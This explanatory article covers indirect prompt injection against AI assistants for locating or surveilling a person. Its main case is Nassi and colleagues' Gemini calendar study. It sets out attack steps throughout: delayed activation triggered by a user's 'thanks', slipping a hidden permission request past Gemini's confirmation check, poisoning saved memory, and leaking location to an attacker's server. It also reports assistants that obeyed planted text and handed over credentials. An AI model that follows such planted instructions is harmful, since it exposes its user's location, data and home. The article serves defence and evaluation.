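# Hidden prompts in ordinary messages as a means of locating, watching or deceiving a person

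## Why a message can give orders to an AI assistant

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. Someone places instructions in text that the software will read, and the software carries them out as though its owner had asked. The attack matters to private individuals because companies now connect such software to email, calendars, phones and household devices, and almost anyone can send a person an email. A sentence in a meeting invitation may steer a system that can look up where its owner is due to be and switch on the heating.

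An assistant is an AI system, built on a language model, that can read a person's data and act through connected tools. A tool is a function the assistant can call, such as reading a calendar, opening a link or switching on a light. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how a central model in Google's Gemini assistants takes the user's request, plans the steps, and calls separate components for mail, calendar, files and home devices, each with its own tools.

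The language model in an AI assistant only produces text. It computes which fragment (a "token", often a word or part of one) is likely to come next in a piece of writing, adds it, and repeats. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software then runs the requested tool and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model has available when it produces its next output, whoever wrote it. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation, and the contents of any email or calendar entry that a tool has just fetched.

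### One invitation, from sender to output

Suppose a colleague sends a woman called Ruth a calendar invitation to lunch. Along with the time and place, the colleague includes a request that any summary of the day end by mentioning that otters would make good accountants. The calendar service stores this text like that of any other event.

On the morning of the lunch, Ruth asks her assistant what is on her calendar that day. The model writes a request to the calendar tool, the tool returns the day's events, and the surrounding software adds them to the context. The context now contains the developer's general instructions, Ruth's question, and the event text, which includes the colleague's request about otters. The model composes its reply from all of this at once. If the injection works, the reply lists Ruth's dentist appointment at ten and her lunch at one, along with a statement that otters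 would make good accountants.

The colleague never logged in to Ruth's account or touched her phone, and each piece of software worked as designed. The problem was that the assistant followed a sentence supplied as information about a lunch as if it were an instruction about the reply. If the colleague had asked it to use another tool instead of asking it to mention otters, the text would have reached the assistant in the same way.

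### Why the model does not keep instructions and information apart

Programmers have already solved a similar problem, called SQL injection (SQL is the language of most databases). If a website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's entry into a template, a visitor who types a fragment of a command into the box for their name can get the database to run it. The fix is to send the command and the entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command.

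Language models have no separate channel for instructions. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour some text over other text, or mark some of it as data, but the underlying technology has no such distinction built in. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority than the program gets to act on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that anyone can fully fix a language model in this respect, and he advises developers to limit the damage it can do.

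Most people's first idea for a fix is still to mark the untrusted text. *Prompt injection* (2025), a series by the independent developer and researcher Simon Willison, includes a test of this from May 2023. A training course had advised developers to put special characters around any text they wanted summarised, so that the model would summarise commands in that text rather than follow them. Willison got the model to write a poem about a panda instead, without altering the special characters. He explained that the model receives everything as one sequence of numbers, in which the difference between marked and unmarked text disappears.

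That was an early model. Current systems label each part of the context by its source, and companies train models to give a user's words authority while treating whatever a tool returns as information only. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels work. They wrapped the same neutral passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Then they gave the models text whose style didn't match its label. When text that sounded like a user arrived under a tool's label, style outweighed the label, and the internal activity mostly resembled that of genuine user text.

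The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Models do not obey every command they read. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, most of the models they tested followed it in no more than 2% of trials, though one small model followed it in 26%. With a more elaborate attack, every model followed the command in between 56% and 70% of trials. Ye and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that current defences rely largely on familiarity with known attacks, which would explain why a new one gets through.

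There is direct evidence that today's models do not reliably separate their user's instructions from other people's text, and this weakness is enough to make the attack possible. How permanent it is remains a matter of judgement. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) calls it "a fundamental property of current LLM technology" and thinks a solution needs new basic science, though that forecast could be wrong.

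### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

A Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" in May 2022, but the name caught on only that September. That month, Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the request and print a taunt, and it did. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, independently proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an attack on databases. He hoped that model makers would offer a fix like the one for databases, with separate channels for instructions and data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of language models.

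Goodside's trick was a direct prompt injection, in which the person typing to the model is the attacker. This usually puts the company that runs the product at risk, because its chatbot may insult people or reveal its confidential instructions.

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on an AI assistant's user. The attacker puts instructions in content that the assistant will read on the user's behalf, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and their own test applications. Most of their examples involved web pages, but they also foresaw an email containing instructions for a personal assistant to gather its owner's data and send it on. They named surveillance as one possible motive.

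Researchers later began to use "promptware" for prompts engineered to behave like malware. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) define it as a family of such prompts that abuse an application's context, permissions and functions. Nassi and colleagues coined a narrower term, "targeted promptware attack", for an indirect injection sent to a chosen victim to get a chosen result.

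Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, and Willison (2024) devoted a post to separating the two. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to do something its makers trained it to refuse, such as helping with a crime. Injection means getting an attacker's words into the model's context. It may need no jailbreak because, as Brodt and colleagues point out, the attacker may want only what the model would do in normal use. Assistants routinely switch on boilers and open links. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives little protection against injection, since the only thing wrong with such a request is who wrote it.

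### What has to be in place before an injection does harm

Ruth's otters were harmless because the reply went only to Ruth and the assistant did nothing else. An attacker who wants to steal data needs more, and Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduces the requirements to three:

- the assistant has access to private data;
- it reads content that an attacker can write;
- it has some way to send data out.

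An ordinary email assistant meets all three conditions because it can search the inbox, reads whatever strangers send, and writes replies. Information can also leave through a request to a web address. The theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. Willison notes that when researchers reported attacks of this kind, the vendors usually responded by blocking the route by which the data left.

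An attacker can cause physical harm without stealing data, for example by turning on a boiler in an empty flat. Instead of a way to send data out, the last requirement on this list, the attacker needs a tool that acts on the world. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of design guidelines for developers, allows for this by widening Willison's third condition to any ability to "change state or communicate externally". Under the rule, an assistant working without human supervision should have at most two of the three properties in one session.

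Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the change and agreed that his own list covered only data theft. He soon objected, however, that Meta's diagram marked any pair of properties as safe, although an assistant that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. A Meta researcher replied that the "private data" condition also covers access to any sensitive system, and Meta relabelled the pairs "lower risk". For a person at home, the question is whether a motorised window counts as a sensitive system. If it does, Meta's rule already forbids an unsupervised assistant from reading strangers' invitations and operating the window in the same session. A developer who sees a window as just a convenience could miss the danger, so Willison's warning is the safer guide.

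### Who might send such a message

Nassi and colleagues match each aim with the kind of person who might have it. A boss or a spouse might want to know where someone is. A burglar might want a door unlocked or a window open. Coworkers and detectives could benefit from someone's data. An obsessive fan of a celebrity, or a personal enemy, might want live video. They also list marketers and political campaigners as senders of spam.

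The attacker in this account needs the victim's email address and the ability to send an email or an invitation, but no expertise in attacking AI systems. People who know the victim have an advantage. Users can set Google Calendar not to add invitations from unknown senders automatically, but a spouse, a manager or a former friend has probably written to the victim before and so counts as known. They are also more likely than a stranger to know whether the victim uses an assistant and what it controls.

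This list of attackers comes from threat modelling, in which security researchers imagine who would want to misuse a system and what they would need. The list is sensible, but Nassi and colleagues did not draw it from police files or interviews with victims, and it does not show how many spouses or burglars have tried such an attack.

### Four grades of evidence

Published claims about these attacks run from things that researchers have filmed to things that somebody thinks could happen. Four grades keep them apart:

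- Seen in real crime: a court case, a police or incident investigation, or a well-documented victim's account shows that someone used the method against a person who had not agreed to it.
- Demonstrated on a live product: researchers made a product that the public was using at the time do the harmful thing, normally on their own accounts and devices, as Nassi and colleagues did with Gemini.
- Demonstrated in a laboratory: the method worked on a test system, or on simulated people.
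- Hypothetical: the steps are plausible, but nobody has shown the result.

A live demonstration shows only that an attack worked on that date, because the vendor may since have blocked it. Laboratory tests that use language models in place of people have a different limit, because people may be harder to persuade. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted steering text in material about a product or service and measured how often simulated users, all of them language models, accepted the offer on an assistant's advice. The acceptance rate rose by an average of 77.4 percentage points in one test environment and by 47.0 and 33.7 in the other two.

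A harm that takes several steps gets the grade of the step with the weakest evidence. Nassi and colleagues used a calendar invitation to open a window in an apartment, so that step is demonstrated on a live product. They also wrote that a burglar could climb in through a window opened this way, but the burglary is hypothetical.

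## How an ordinary message takes control of the assistant

The sentence about otters in Ruth's lunch invitation changed one reply and nothing else. For a similar sentence to make the assistant open a window or give away her diary, five things have to happen in order. First, the message arrives somewhere the assistant looks. Second, Ruth asks a question that makes it look there. Third, a tool returns the part of the message that contains the instruction. Fourth, the model follows the instruction. Fifth, the software around the model lets it call the tool the attacker wants it to use.

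### What has to be true at each stage

Delivering the message is usually the easy part. Anyone with Ruth's email address can email her, and anyone with her number can send a text that triggers a notification on her phone. Whether an invitation reaches her calendar depends on a setting.

Then Ruth has to ask the assistant something. When Nassi and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini through calendar invitations, a question about upcoming events was enough. They call this a "1/2-click" attack, halfway between one that needs a click and one that needs nothing from the victim, because people check their meetings and mail many times a day. But if the planted event is next month and Ruth asks only about today, the calendar tool would not normally return it. Some software may process the message without a question. Nassi and colleagues point to Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications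 as they arrive, but they did not test it, so that version of the attack is hypothetical.

The tool also has to return the part of the message that contains the hidden instructions. A calendar event has a title, a place, a description and a guest list, and an assistant may pass only some of these to the model. On their project page, Nassi, Cohen and Yair list event titles, email subject lines and document titles as the places where their instructions worked.

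Once the text is in the context, the model may still ignore it, as most models do with a plain command. If the model follows the instruction, the assistant still needs a suitable tool and permission to use it without asking the user first. An attacker cannot take over a person's home devices this way if none are connected to the assistant. In the calendar study, the attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android because they relied on that operating system's permissions.

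### The calendar study

Nassi and colleagues tested three assistants that the public was using in early 2025: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They attacked only their own accounts, in a controlled environment, through invitations, emails and shared documents. They estimated that someone with degree-level computing skills, a laptop and the victim's email address could prepare the attack in under a day.

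The paper describes fourteen scenarios in five groups. Some change only what the assistant tells the user during one conversation, such as by adding an advertisement or abuse. Others plant false information in its saved memory, misuse the calendar's tools to delete an appointment, start a different part of the assistant, such as the one that controls home devices, or launch another app on the phone. In these scenarios, an attacker can learn the victim's approximate location, obtain live video and open a window in the victim's home.

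Nassi and colleagues count all fourteen as demonstrated, but their own account supports only eleven, each demonstrated on a live product. For false information in saved memory, they relied on someone else's earlier demonstration. They inferred that phishing was possible because they had made Gemini recommend a link, and that a self-spreading version was possible because they had extracted the subject of an email.

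The researchers reported the work to Google on 22 February 2025. By the time they published it that August, Google had extended user confirmation, tightened its checks on links and improved its software for detecting injected instructions. Google's statement calls the scenarios "theoretical", but the researchers had filmed them happening on Google's own product.

### Who can put an event on someone's calendar

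According to Google's help page *Manage invitations in Calendar*, Calendar can be set to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds to the emailed invitation. A known sender is someone in the user's contacts, someone in the same organisation, or someone the user has dealt with before. Google introduced the known-senders option in July 2022, and *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) announced it as a measure against spam.

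Nassi and colleagues assumed that most people keep the default setting and that it accepts invitations from everyone, but they did not measure how many people keep it. Settings have since become more varied. Figueiredo notes in a help page for the scheduling service Zeeg that some users now start with the known-senders setting. Brown University switched its own default to known senders because the old one "posed a high security risk". In August 2026 Google began to let administrators restrict which settings their staff can choose, partly because of malicious content in invitations. The default is still "From everyone", according to a repost of the notice on Note.

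A stricter setting keeps a stranger's event off the calendar, but Google still emails the invitation. An assistant that reads the inbox could find the same text there, and Nassi and colleagues also delivered instructions through email subject lines. None of these studies tested whether an invitation kept off the calendar can still work as an attack by email, but the calendar setting would not prevent it.

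The known-sender setting does much less against a spouse or a former friend, who is probably a known sender already. A colleague at the same organisation counts as known even if they have never written to the victim. A sender can also stay known after a relationship ends, since Google's instructions for making a known sender unknown again involve finding and deleting the saved contact. The strictest setting holds back even a spouse's invitation until the victim accepts it, but people generally accept a spouse's invitation to something ordinary like lunch.

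Victims have had a better tool for this case since August 2026. Google (2026) announced that blocking someone in Calendar removes the current event and stops new invitations from that person. If the victim also allows invitations only from known senders, Calendar should treat any new account the blocked person opens as an unknown sender. However, the victim first has to suspect the right person. Changing the invitation setting alone does not remove an existing event, because the setting applies only to new invitations.

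Google warns that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. Nassi and colleagues think this social drawback could put people off using the setting.

### Why the attack waits for a "thank you"

Nassi and colleagues could not open a window just by getting an instruction into Gemini's context. Gemini had separate components for the calendar, home devices and other jobs, and Google had limited them in two ways. Only the central model could start a component, and each component worked in a private context and returned only its output. An instruction read by the calendar component therefore could not start the component for home devices.

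The gap was in the calendar component's output, which carried the planted instruction into the central model's context along with the day's events. The instruction stayed there for the rest of the conversation. Under it, the model was to wait until the user next said something ordinary, such as thanks, and then act. When the user did, the calendar lookup was over, and the central model was answering what looked like a new message from its user. It started the home component, which it was allowed to do.

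This is delayed activation, a technique the security researcher Johann Rehberger had published earlier. In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he explains that Gemini generally does not call certain sensitive tools while it is processing untrusted data. The delay postpones the call until that restriction no longer applies.

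Brodt and colleagues describe how a delayed instruction also defeats a more general defence. Some developers make an assistant settle its plan before it reads anything untrusted and forbid it to change the plan afterwards. A delayed instruction leaves that plan unchanged and takes effect in the next one, which the assistant makes when the user replies.

The drawback for the attacker is that this method requires a second action from the victim. If Ruth reads her schedule and closes the app, the instruction never takes effect in that conversation. Attacks that only change the assistant's words can skip the second step because they need no other component.

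### Any app that can raise a notification

Google's fixes blocked delayed activation in its original form, and SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, investigated how to get around them. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes an attack on Gemini's voice assistant through the Android tool that reads out notifications. The tool returns text from incoming messages whichever app delivered them, so the attack could arrive through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, Messenger or ordinary text messages, regardless of the victim's calendar settings.

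Planted text could immediately change what Gemini told the user, including by attributing a made-up message to a real contact. Getting Gemini to call tools was harder. When the SafeBreach researcher tried an ordinary delayed instruction to open a window, Gemini refused every time. But if Gemini openly asked whether to open the window and the user said yes, the window opened. SafeBreach could not see Google's software, so the researcher inferred from trial and error that a security check was comparing Gemini's last output with the user's reply to see whether the reply made sense as permission.

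The new attack satisfied that check by placing a harmless question in Gemini's output next to a permission request that the user would not notice or understand. When the user answered "yes" to the question, the answer counted as approval of the request. This let SafeBreach regain nearly all the capabilities from the calendar study, including control of home devices and video.

Voice makes the attack easier because it supplies the second action that delayed activation needs. When Gemini asks a question aloud, it opens the microphone and waits for an answer. People also tend to have notifications read to them when they can't look at the phone, such as while driving, so they are less likely to notice that what Gemini says doesn't match the screen.

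SafeBreach reported the attack on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped it. The evidence consists of filmed demonstrations on a live product, without success rates. They show that the attack worked, but not how often it would have worked on someone who wasn't expecting it.

### Instructions that outlast the conversation

An invitation stays on the calendar after the conversation ends, so an instruction hidden in it can lie dormant until the assistant fetches it again. Brodt and colleagues distinguish this kind of persistence from an instruction in the assistant's saved memory. Saved memory holds facts that the user wants the assistant to remember, such as a job or a dietary preference, and the assistant adds them to the context in every later conversation. Deleting the event removes the dormant instruction, but not one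 that has already reached saved memory.

Rehberger attacked Gemini before Nassi and colleagues did. In the autumn of 2024, he paid for a month of its subscription service and tried to alter its saved memory through a document. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, records that he and other researchers implanted false data. The entry is dated 11 February 2025, less than two weeks before Nassi and colleagues reported their own work to Google.

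SafeBreach later explained that delayed activation had triggered Gemini's other tools in the calendar study but had never got it to save a memory or schedule a recurring action, as if Google applied a stricter check to those features. It isn't clear why Rehberger's attack on Gemini's memory had worked. Techzine's report on his attack describes limits that Google had placed on automatic changes to memory, and Google may have tightened them between the two tests. It might also have mattered that Rehberger used a document rather than a calendar invitation.

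The notification attack got past the stricter check because Gemini's software treated the user as having agreed. In demonstrations on the live product, SafeBreach made Gemini remember a false name for its user and create a task that would read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m.

A wrong name is a nuisance, but an attacker could save something more harmful in the same memory. SafeBreach argues that the effect would spread to the victim's tablet, computer and smart speaker, because memory is saved to the Google account rather than to one phone. This is plausible given how the feature works, but SafeBreach doesn't describe testing it on a second device.

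The daily task may be the more serious of the two. According to Brodt and colleagues, controlling an assistant remotely over time requires that the attacker's instructions persist and that the assistant keep fetching new text that the attacker can write. They cite a demonstration from October 2024 in which an entry in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly fetch new commands from a web page. A task that reads new messages every evening seems to meet both conditions for anyone who can message the victim. SafeBreach showed only that Gemini created the task, so using it to keep sending new commands remains hypothetical.

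Victims can check for some of this. Gemini has a page listing what it has saved about its user, and an entry the user never requested is a warning sign.

### A contact's name or the label on a map pin

The same weakness appears outside Google's products. OpenClaw is an assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can open files and run programs, so a successful injection can do a great deal. *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, from the security company Imperva, examines what happens when a user passes the assistant a contact card or a shared location.

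OpenClaw marked text from the web as untrusted before giving it to the model, but it pasted contact names and the labels on location pins into the user's message without marking them. Nothing showed the model where a name ended and an instruction began. For contacts shared in the app's own format, the name was the only field that OpenClaw always sent to the model, so an instruction elsewhere on the card might never have reached it.

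The victim had to receive the contact or pin and then share it with the assistant, perhaps to look up a business. In Imperva's tests with a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the assistant then downloaded and ran a program from the researchers' server. The program only created an empty file, to prove that it had run. An instruction hidden in an ordinary image failed, probably because developers have trained models on that well-known trick. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that current defences depend largely on familiarity with the attack.

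OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.23 by moving contact names and pin labels into a separate channel for untrusted information. Imperva saw other personal assistants handle such text in a similar way to OpenClaw before the fix, so their users can't assume the fix protects them.

The apps cut the contact's name short on screen, so the victim didn't see the instruction. Attackers may want to hide an instruction from both the victim and the filter. Brodt and colleagues describe text that a model can read but a person looking at the screen can't see, and text disguised so that a filter doesn't recognise it.

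Sometimes the request doesn't need to be hidden. The Hacker News reported a test by the security company Varonis, which connected an OpenClaw assistant to a mailbox of invented business data. In an email from an outside address, the sender posed as a team leader in an emergency and asked for login details. The assistant sent them despite instructions to verify senders first. A spouse or colleague could write a more convincing request than a stranger, though Varonis tested only business pretexts.

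The same report describes a flaw in OpenClaw's list of permitted senders on five messaging platforms. OpenClaw matched senders by display name, which anyone can change, so an attacker could get onto the list by taking a permitted person's name. The developers have patched this too.

### Text on the phone's screen

Some assistants operate a phone by looking at the screen and tapping. They rely heavily on the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that Android provides for tools such as screen readers. Any text in that description reaches the model, including text that the app never shows on screen.

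*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested two such systems, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, on real Android phones. The researchers gave the assistant an innocent task, such as summarising the day's events, and planted an instruction in something it would see while doing the task. In most tests the instruction was to open the phone's settings, find a software version number and report it. They ran 420 trials with two freely available models, Gemma and Qwen.

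With Gemma, MobileRun completed the attacker's task in 82% of trials and Mobile-Use in 75%. With Qwen, the rates were 54% and 15%. Success also depended on where the instruction was placed. On MobileRun, an instruction in a notification succeeded in 80% of trials with Gemma and 25% with Qwen, compared with 70% and 60% for one in a calendar event's description and 85% and 65% for one in a contact's notes. Giving the assistant screenshots as well as the text description helped in some set-ups but not consistently.

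Deivasigamani and colleagues recorded separately whether the assistant adopted the planted instruction, whether it acted on it and whether it finished the job. When Mobile-Use with Qwen summarised calendar events, the attack failed because the assistant never delivered the version number, but it adopted the instruction in three of five trials and began to carry it out in two. Counting only completed attacks would have made the defence look perfect, even though the assistant had already departed from its user's task.

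These results belong in the laboratory grade. The phones were real, but the researchers wrote all the content, chose the models and ran each set-up only five times. The results show that the choice of model and the software around it can both greatly change the odds of a successful attack, but they don't show how a commercial assistant would perform.

### The entry points compared

| Entry point | What the sender needs | What the user does | Where it worked | Fixed? |
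|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitation | The victim's email address, and a calendar setting that lets the sender in | Asks about upcoming events; for most tools, then replies | Gemini assistants; launching other apps only on Android | Google deployed defences before publication in August 2025 |
| Email or shared document | The victim's email address | Asks about emails or files; for most tools, then replies | Gemini assistants; launching other apps only on Android | As above |
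| Phone notification | Any app that can send the victim a message | Has notifications read aloud; for tools, then answers a question | Gemini's voice assistant on Android | Google confirmed a fix on 14 November 2025 |
| Contact card or location pin | A way to send it, and a reason for the victim to pass it on | Shares it with the assistant | OpenClaw | Yes, in version 2026.4.23 |
| Text on the phone's screen | Control of some text that the assistant will see | Gives the assistant an everyday task | MobileRun and Mobile-Use on Android | The researchers proposed defences but did not test them |

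A "yes" in the last column applies only to the attack that the researchers reported, and a variant may still work. SafeBreach reported its way around Google's calendar defences in the same month that Nassi and colleagues published the original attack. Calendar invitations were an entry point again that December, in Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for companies. Brodt and colleagues list that case, known as GeminiJack, among attacks that needed no click from the victim. An attacker could start a leak of company data by sharing a document or sending an invitation.

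## What an attacker can learn about where someone is

Suppose Ruth's husband wants to know where she is this afternoon. A hidden instruction in a message to her could draw on four sources of information about her location. Her phone reveals an internet address whenever it opens a link. Her assistant may already have a rough location for her. Her calendar and inbox contain her plans. Her phone can work out its position to within a few metres, and some of her apps may have permission to read it.

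Some of these sources can narrow a person's location to a single building, others only to half a country. They also cover different periods. An internet address relates to where a device is now, a home town saved last year may be out of date, and a calendar entry can show where the person will be on a future date.

### The address a phone reveals when it opens a link

A web server needs an address to send a page to, so every device that opens a link reveals the internet address (IP address) it is connecting from. In a home, this address normally belongs to the router, and everyone on the Wi-Fi shares it. Whoever runs the server can estimate where the device is by looking the address up in a database that lists a probable place for it. This is called IP geolocation, and it doesn't require the visitor's permission.

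Nassi and colleagues geolocated a Gemini user by estimating the location from the phone's internet address, without reading its satellite position. After the user asked the usual question about events and said "thanks", Gemini opened a page on the researchers' server in the phone's browser, and the server received the address.

They also don't report how far the estimate was from the phone. The phrase "neighborhood or town" comes from the scale they used to rate harm to privacy, where it is an example of "moderate" harm. On the same scale, stealing someone's meetings counts as "severe" and live video as "critical". The town-level figure is therefore an assumption used for the rating, and other people's measurements are a better guide to how precisely an attacker could locate someone.

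The attack itself is demonstrated on a live product, for a single sighting in the present. Google has since added defences against it.

### How far off the estimate is

The error depends mostly on whether the phone is using a fixed line, such as home Wi-Fi, or a mobile network. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) checked four major databases against 37,302 observations from known places in 175 countries in *Lost in the Prefix*. On fixed lines, the median error ranged from 3 km for the best database to 16 km for the worst. On mobile networks, it ranged from 179 to 207 km.

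Even on fixed lines, the worst tenth of the estimates were off by hundreds of kilometres. Depending on the database, 9% to 20% of estimates in Europe were off by more than 100 km, compared with 66% to 72% in Africa. The databases rarely got the country wrong.

The mobile figure probably overstates the error for a phone in London or Chicago, because most of the mobile measurements came from schools in poorer countries, where the databases do badly in general. Saxon and Feamster (2021), in *GPS-Based Geolocation of Consumer IP Addresses*, studied three large US cities, using satellite positions that smartphones had reported along with their internet addresses. Their best result was a median error of 2.62 km, on fixed lines in New York. They too found that the databases did worse on mobile networks, so only the size of the difference is in doubt.

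Mobile carriers often give many phones one shared public IP address, and the phones' traffic enters the internet at a central gateway that may be far from all of them. *Mobile IP Geolocation Really Is Worse*, a blog post from Ipregistry, a company that sells location data, illustrates this with three phone users in Kisumu, Eldoret and Mombasa, which are about 260 to 440 km from Nairobi. All three share an address whose traffic enters the internet in Nairobi, so every look-up returns Nairobi. Even a perfect database would return the same answer, because the address contains no information about which town a phone is in.

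Databases also introduce error by listing one location for a whole range of neighbouring addresses. Nabi and colleagues found that about 70% of the mobile ranges they could check included addresses in places more than 100 km apart.

Travel abroad makes a person harder to locate. A phone roaming abroad may appear to be in its home country, according to IPinfo, one of the four companies whose databases Nabi and colleagues checked. If Ruth flies to Lisbon and uses mobile data there, her husband might conclude that she never left.

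A virtual private network (VPN) sends a device's traffic through another computer, so websites see that computer's address. The look-up then finds the VPN's server, which may be in a different country. MaxMind's *IP geolocation accuracy*, a page by another of those four companies, says services such as Apple's iCloud Private Relay give weaker protection. They hide the user's own address but replace it with one from the same general region, so an attacker could still learn roughly which part of the country someone is in.

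Paying for better data doesn't help much. Nabi and colleagues compared the free and commercial versions of one database and found that the median error over all connections was 19 km with the free version and 17 km with the commercial one, while the mobile error was 186 km with both. MaxMind's free database includes an "accuracy radius" for each estimate, but the true error exceeded that radius in 51% of cases, which limits its use for deciding which results to trust.

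If Ruth opened a link on her home Wi-Fi, it would probably reveal her part of town, which her husband already knows. When she is out, her phone is more likely to be on a mobile network, so the location estimate may be useless.

Some people can learn more from the exact IP address than from the database. Saxon and Feamster found that home connections in major US cities usually keep the same address for months. Ruth's husband uses the same Wi-Fi as she does and could find out its address. If her phone opened a link from that address, he would know it was at home. A different address would be weaker evidence, since phones at home sometimes use mobile data. Nassi and colleagues didn't try this, and its use in an injection attack remains hypothetical.

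### How many people are inside the circle

The error in a location estimate is easier to judge as a number of people than as a distance. If the error radius is *r* and the population density is *d*, a circle of that radius contains about π*r*²*d* people. With a radius of 5 km and 3,000 people per square kilometre, a plausible density for a city, the circle contains about 236,000 people.

A phone's own position is much more precise. In Saxon and Feamster's data, the median accuracy of satellite positions, by the phones' own estimates, was 17 metres in the 2020 sample and 11 metres in the 2021 sample. A circle with a 17-metre radius contains about three people at the same density.

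| Error radius | Where the figure comes from | Area of the circle | People at 3,000 per square km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km | Worst fixed-line median in Nabi and colleagues | 804 square km | 2.4 million |
| 5 km | The worked example | 79 square km | 236,000 |
| 2.62 km | Best fixed-line median in Saxon and Feamster | 22 square km | 65,000 |
| 17 m | Median phone accuracy in 2020, in Saxon and Feamster | 0.0009 square km | 3 |

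The table leaves out the mobile errors because they cover areas too large for a single density to make sense. A circle with a radius of 200 km covers about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of England.

The formula overstates the attacker's success when the radius is a median error, because the person is outside the circle half the time. It also assumes people are spread evenly over flat ground. New York City has around 11,000 people per square kilometre, so even the best result in the table would only narrow the search there to about 237,000 people. A block of flats can have dozens of residents within 17 metres of a point, and a position on a map doesn't show which floor someone is on.

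More importantly, the formula applies to a stranger who knows nothing else about the victim. Ruth's husband may only want to know whether she is at her office, as she told him, or in the town 40 km away where her friend lives. He could learn that from an estimate with a 5 km error, without having to pick her out of a crowd of 236,000.

The look-up could also give the wrong answer. On a mobile network, it might place Ruth in her friend's town while she is at her desk. A jealous partner may believe and act on a bad estimate that a security researcher could discard, so an inaccurate location can still be dangerous.

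### Location the assistant already has

Some assistants have a location for the user in their context before the conversation starts, so that they can answer questions about the weather or nearby restaurants. An attacker who controls the assistant's output can try to make it send out that location along with the rest of the context.

Willison noted in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* in December 2024 that the standing instructions for Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, already began with the user's name, Twitter handle and location. He was commenting on another researcher's report of several ways to steal data from Grok. xAI had closed all the issues in that report as "Informational", which frustrated the researcher.

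In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI published *Zero-click Grok data theft*, which describes a working attack. When a user asked Grok to summarise a web page that the researchers had prepared, Grok sent their server the user's name, approximate location and subscription tier, along with everything the user had typed in that conversation. It didn't ask for confirmation or show a warning.

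Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and Adversa AI could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. xAI does not appear to have announced a fix since. Adversa AI demonstrated the theft on a live product, and the attack may still work.

Adversa AI calls the location "coarse" but doesn't give a distance. It also doesn't establish where the location comes from. If xAI works it out from the user's IP address, it will have the same errors as any other IP geolocation. The attack started from a web page, so an attacker targeting a particular person would have to send them the link and hope they asked Grok to summarise it. Adversa AI didn't test whether people would do this.

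A person's conversation with an AI may reveal more about their whereabouts than their location data does. Someone who asks Grok how to get to a certain hospital by nine on Monday has revealed where they plan to be and when. In Adversa AI's demonstration, the conversation contained a summary of the user's health. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, advises people not to paste sensitive health or work details into AI chats unless they understand how the company handles them. The same caution would make sense for travel plans.

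The security company Tenable had found similar weaknesses in Gemini a year earlier. Gemini has the user's location as well as its saved memory, also called "saved information". Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that an injected instruction could make Gemini send both to an outside server while fetching a web page. Google had already blocked some older routes, such as images and links in Gemini's replies, but those defences didn't cover the tool that fetches pages. Tenable reported the flaw on 16 April 2025, Google fixed it on 18 June, and Tenable confirmed the next day that the attack no longer worked.

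Tenable's *The Trifecta*, published that September, gives a fuller account. The researchers used an invented victim and confirmed that the victim's data had arrived on their server. They also found a second way to get the same information, through a version of Gemini that used a person's search history to personalise its answers. A malicious website could add entries to that history, and Gemini then treated them as instructions. For this attack to work, the victim had to visit the website, talk to Gemini later and click a link in its reply. Google withdrew the vulnerable model.

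Tenable doesn't say how precise Gemini's location was either. Its example of a stolen record includes a name and "San Francisco", which suggests the location was a city, but the record is only an illustration. Saved information can also be out of date, because Gemini stores what the user told it. The entry for a woman who has moved out to get away from a partner may still give her old town. She is in more danger if she has told Gemini about the move so that it can find her a new doctor, because the entry then gives her new town.

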